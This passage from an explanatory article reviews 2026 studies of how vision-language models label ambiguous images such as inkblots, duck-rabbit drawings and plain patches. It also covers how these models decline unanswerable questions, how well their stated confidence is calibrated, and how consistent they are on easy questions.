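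CLIP's answers depended heavily on how the list described "other". With "none of the above", the smaller CLIP put only 0.5% of the shuffled regions in that category. Chen and colleagues then described each category with four phrases, such as "household objects without a face" for "other", and averaged their vectors. The share of shuffled regions in "other" rose to 62%, and the share of plain patches to 98%. Both versions of CLIP now answered "human" more often for intact regions than for any of the three main controls. When "other" was described only as "not a face", CLIP labeled 86% of plain patches "human". A catch-all label for CLIP therefore seems to work better if it describes what the leftover images might show. That is hard to do for every possible image, and even with the four-phrase descriptions, the larger CLIP labeled 58% of the regions "human" after a different kind of scrambling.

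These models are small and old by current standards. CLIP dates from 2021, and the three generative models have between about two and seven billion parameters. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current large models, although it would require only their answers. The results for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would label a plain patch. The controls would be just as useful with those models. If a model labels the kaleidoscope pattern "quilt" and gives the same label to a patch of the pattern's average colour, the label probably comes from the prompt.

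### Free answers to ambiguous images

A model that writes its own answer could report that an image has two readings. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, tested this with the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, but usually only one at a time. They asked five versions of LLaVA to list every animal in the image. All five favoured the duck, but a slight rotation made the rabbit the more probable answer.

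The models' next-token probabilities reflect some of the ambiguity, since both animals get a share and the shares shift as the image turns, but the finished answer usually doesn't. Takatsuki and colleagues also made 50 new duck-rabbit images, because the models might have memorised the famous one. Even at the angle where LLaVA-1.5 gave the two animals equal probability, answers naming more than one animal got only about 10% of the probability. The model could list two animals, since such answers got at least 98% for pictures of a duck beside a rabbit.

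The models apparently treated the drawing as one object with two possible names. When asked how many objects it showed, they answered "1" with a probability of at least 88%. Another ambiguous picture can show a raven or a bear, depending on what the viewer takes as the background. For this picture, three of the five models assigned a lower probability to there being only one object. Those three gave 43% to 51% of the probability to answers that named both animals.

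Hints in the prompt also changed the answer. Adding "It's Easter" made the rabbit more probable, but the same kind of hint had almost no effect on a picture that showed only a duck. The hints seem to have favored one of the readings that the image already supported, whereas in the plain patches of Chen and colleagues the label came from the words alone. Four models from other families behaved similarly, but they were also fairly small.

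The standard question about an inkblot, "What might it be?", supplies no options. Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, showed the ten Rorschach inkblot cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0. GPT-4o answered the standard question and reported being familiar with the test. The other two didn't always name anything specific at first, so the researchers told them to respond as a human test-taker, in effect pressing them for an answer. All three then described something in every card.

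GPT-4o gave 15 answers, 13 of them for the whole blot, while Gemini gave 20, 16 of them for details. Free answers can thus name different parts of an image, which a softmax list of competing labels cannot do. GPT-4o and Grok 3 each described one aggressive scene and offered a milder reading of it, so free answers sometimes include alternatives. Csigó and Cserey ran the test only once per model, so they couldn't measure how much the answers would vary between runs.

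A model may also repeat published interpretations of a card from its training data without relying much on the image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated new inkblots in *GenPT* for this reason. But their models answered as assigned characters, so the answers don't show how a model would label an inkblot by default.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on a choice designed to have two equally good answers. It used the checker-shadow illusion, in which two squares are the same colour but a shadow makes one look lighter. Each model had to pick one of the squares at random. Gemini 3.1 Flash picked the same square in all 50 trials in both English and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked the same square in English but chose almost evenly in Chinese. A model can therefore repeat an answer 50 times because of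 a bias tied to the prompt, even when the image gives no reason to prefer that answer.

### Declining to answer

In the MM-UPD benchmark, the kaleidoscope pattern with a list of ImageNet labels counts as absent answer detection, meaning that the question suits the image but the right answer isn't among the options. *Dr. No* (2026) explains that the benchmark also includes options that don't suit the question and questions that don't suit the image. Under its strictest score, a model must answer the ordinary version of a question correctly and decline the altered version, so it can't do well by always declining.

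Benchmarks that test whether models recognize unanswerable questions can be easier than they look. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on only the question and options, identified which MM-UPD questions were unanswerable with 90% accuracy without using the image. The paper also objects that these benchmarks usually offer "unanswerable" as an option, which tests whether a model can choose it but not whether it would decline unprompted.

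They therefore wrote questions about ordinary photographs, half of which the photograph couldn't answer, and removed those whose wording gave this away. They asked eleven models each question directly, and then asked separately whether the photograph could answer it:

| Models | Declined an unanswerable question unprompted | Identified it as unanswerable when asked | Wrongly rejected an answerable one when asked |
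|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The first two columns suggest that the models had much of the information they needed but didn't use it in their answers. Further evidence comes from He and Chen's study of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A score computed from the model's internal numbers just before it answered separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. He and Chen suspect that ordinary training rewards answers so heavily that the model answers unanswerable questions anyway. When they trained it to decide first whether to answer, the share of correct decisions rose from 57% to 86%.

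Asking every model whether a question is answerable also leads to rejections of answerable questions, as the last column shows. Suppose users submit 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. At the closed models' rates, the models would reject 95 of the unanswerable questions but also 284 of the answerable ones, so three quarters of the rejections would be mistakes. Another AI model helped decide which questions counted as unanswerable, though a manual check of 100 test examples found 93% of the annotations accurate.

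Prompts can encourage models to decline without asking them to judge each question separately. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered science exam questions by, for example, hiding part of a diagram, blurring it or adding a contradiction. They then tried asking the models to state their confidence from 1 to 5, and warning them of consequences for wrong answers. The table shows how many of the unanswerable questions each model declined:

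| Model | Ordinary prompt | Stated confidence | Warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 39.0% | 37.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% | 22.5% |

With both changes, accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 3 to 8 points, a small loss compared with Claude's gain of 55 points. Adding a second model to check the first reduced accuracy more. With this check and the ordinary prompt, Claude declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 61% to 38%. Across the whole benchmark, Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models tended to decline when evidence was missing, but tried to interpret evidence that was damaged or contradictory. A kaleidoscope pattern is complete and sharp, so it may not prompt a refusal as a missing diagram does.

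### Stated confidence and confident mistakes

A user can get a confidence score from a generative model by reading the softmax values of the answer's tokens, if the provider makes them available, or by asking the model for a number. The model generates that number as text, and no formula ties a "5" to any share of correct answers. Researchers have to measure the number's calibration separately, as they do for softmax values.

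The softmax value can be high even when the answer hardly depends on the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports six examples in which three models, including Qwen3-VL, gave wrong answers with more than 99% confidence. In some, the model denied that a visible object was there, and in others it named the wrong colour. When the researchers removed the relevant part of the image, the answers barely changed. Six chosen examples can't show how common such answers are, but they show that a confidence threshold would accept them.

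A stable answer isn't necessarily reliable here either. Removing the relevant part of the image should change the answer, unlike a flip or a small crop, so it is a bad sign if the answer stays the same.

### Consistency on easy questions

Current models still give inconsistent answers to some questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, some with images and some with text alone. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly.

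The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average was 85.8%. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes that fall at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But a user who checks a single answer sees only the higher figure. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between getting at least one answer in a family right and getting them right consistently was 80 points.

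Models fail more often on these 544 questions than on easy questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols.
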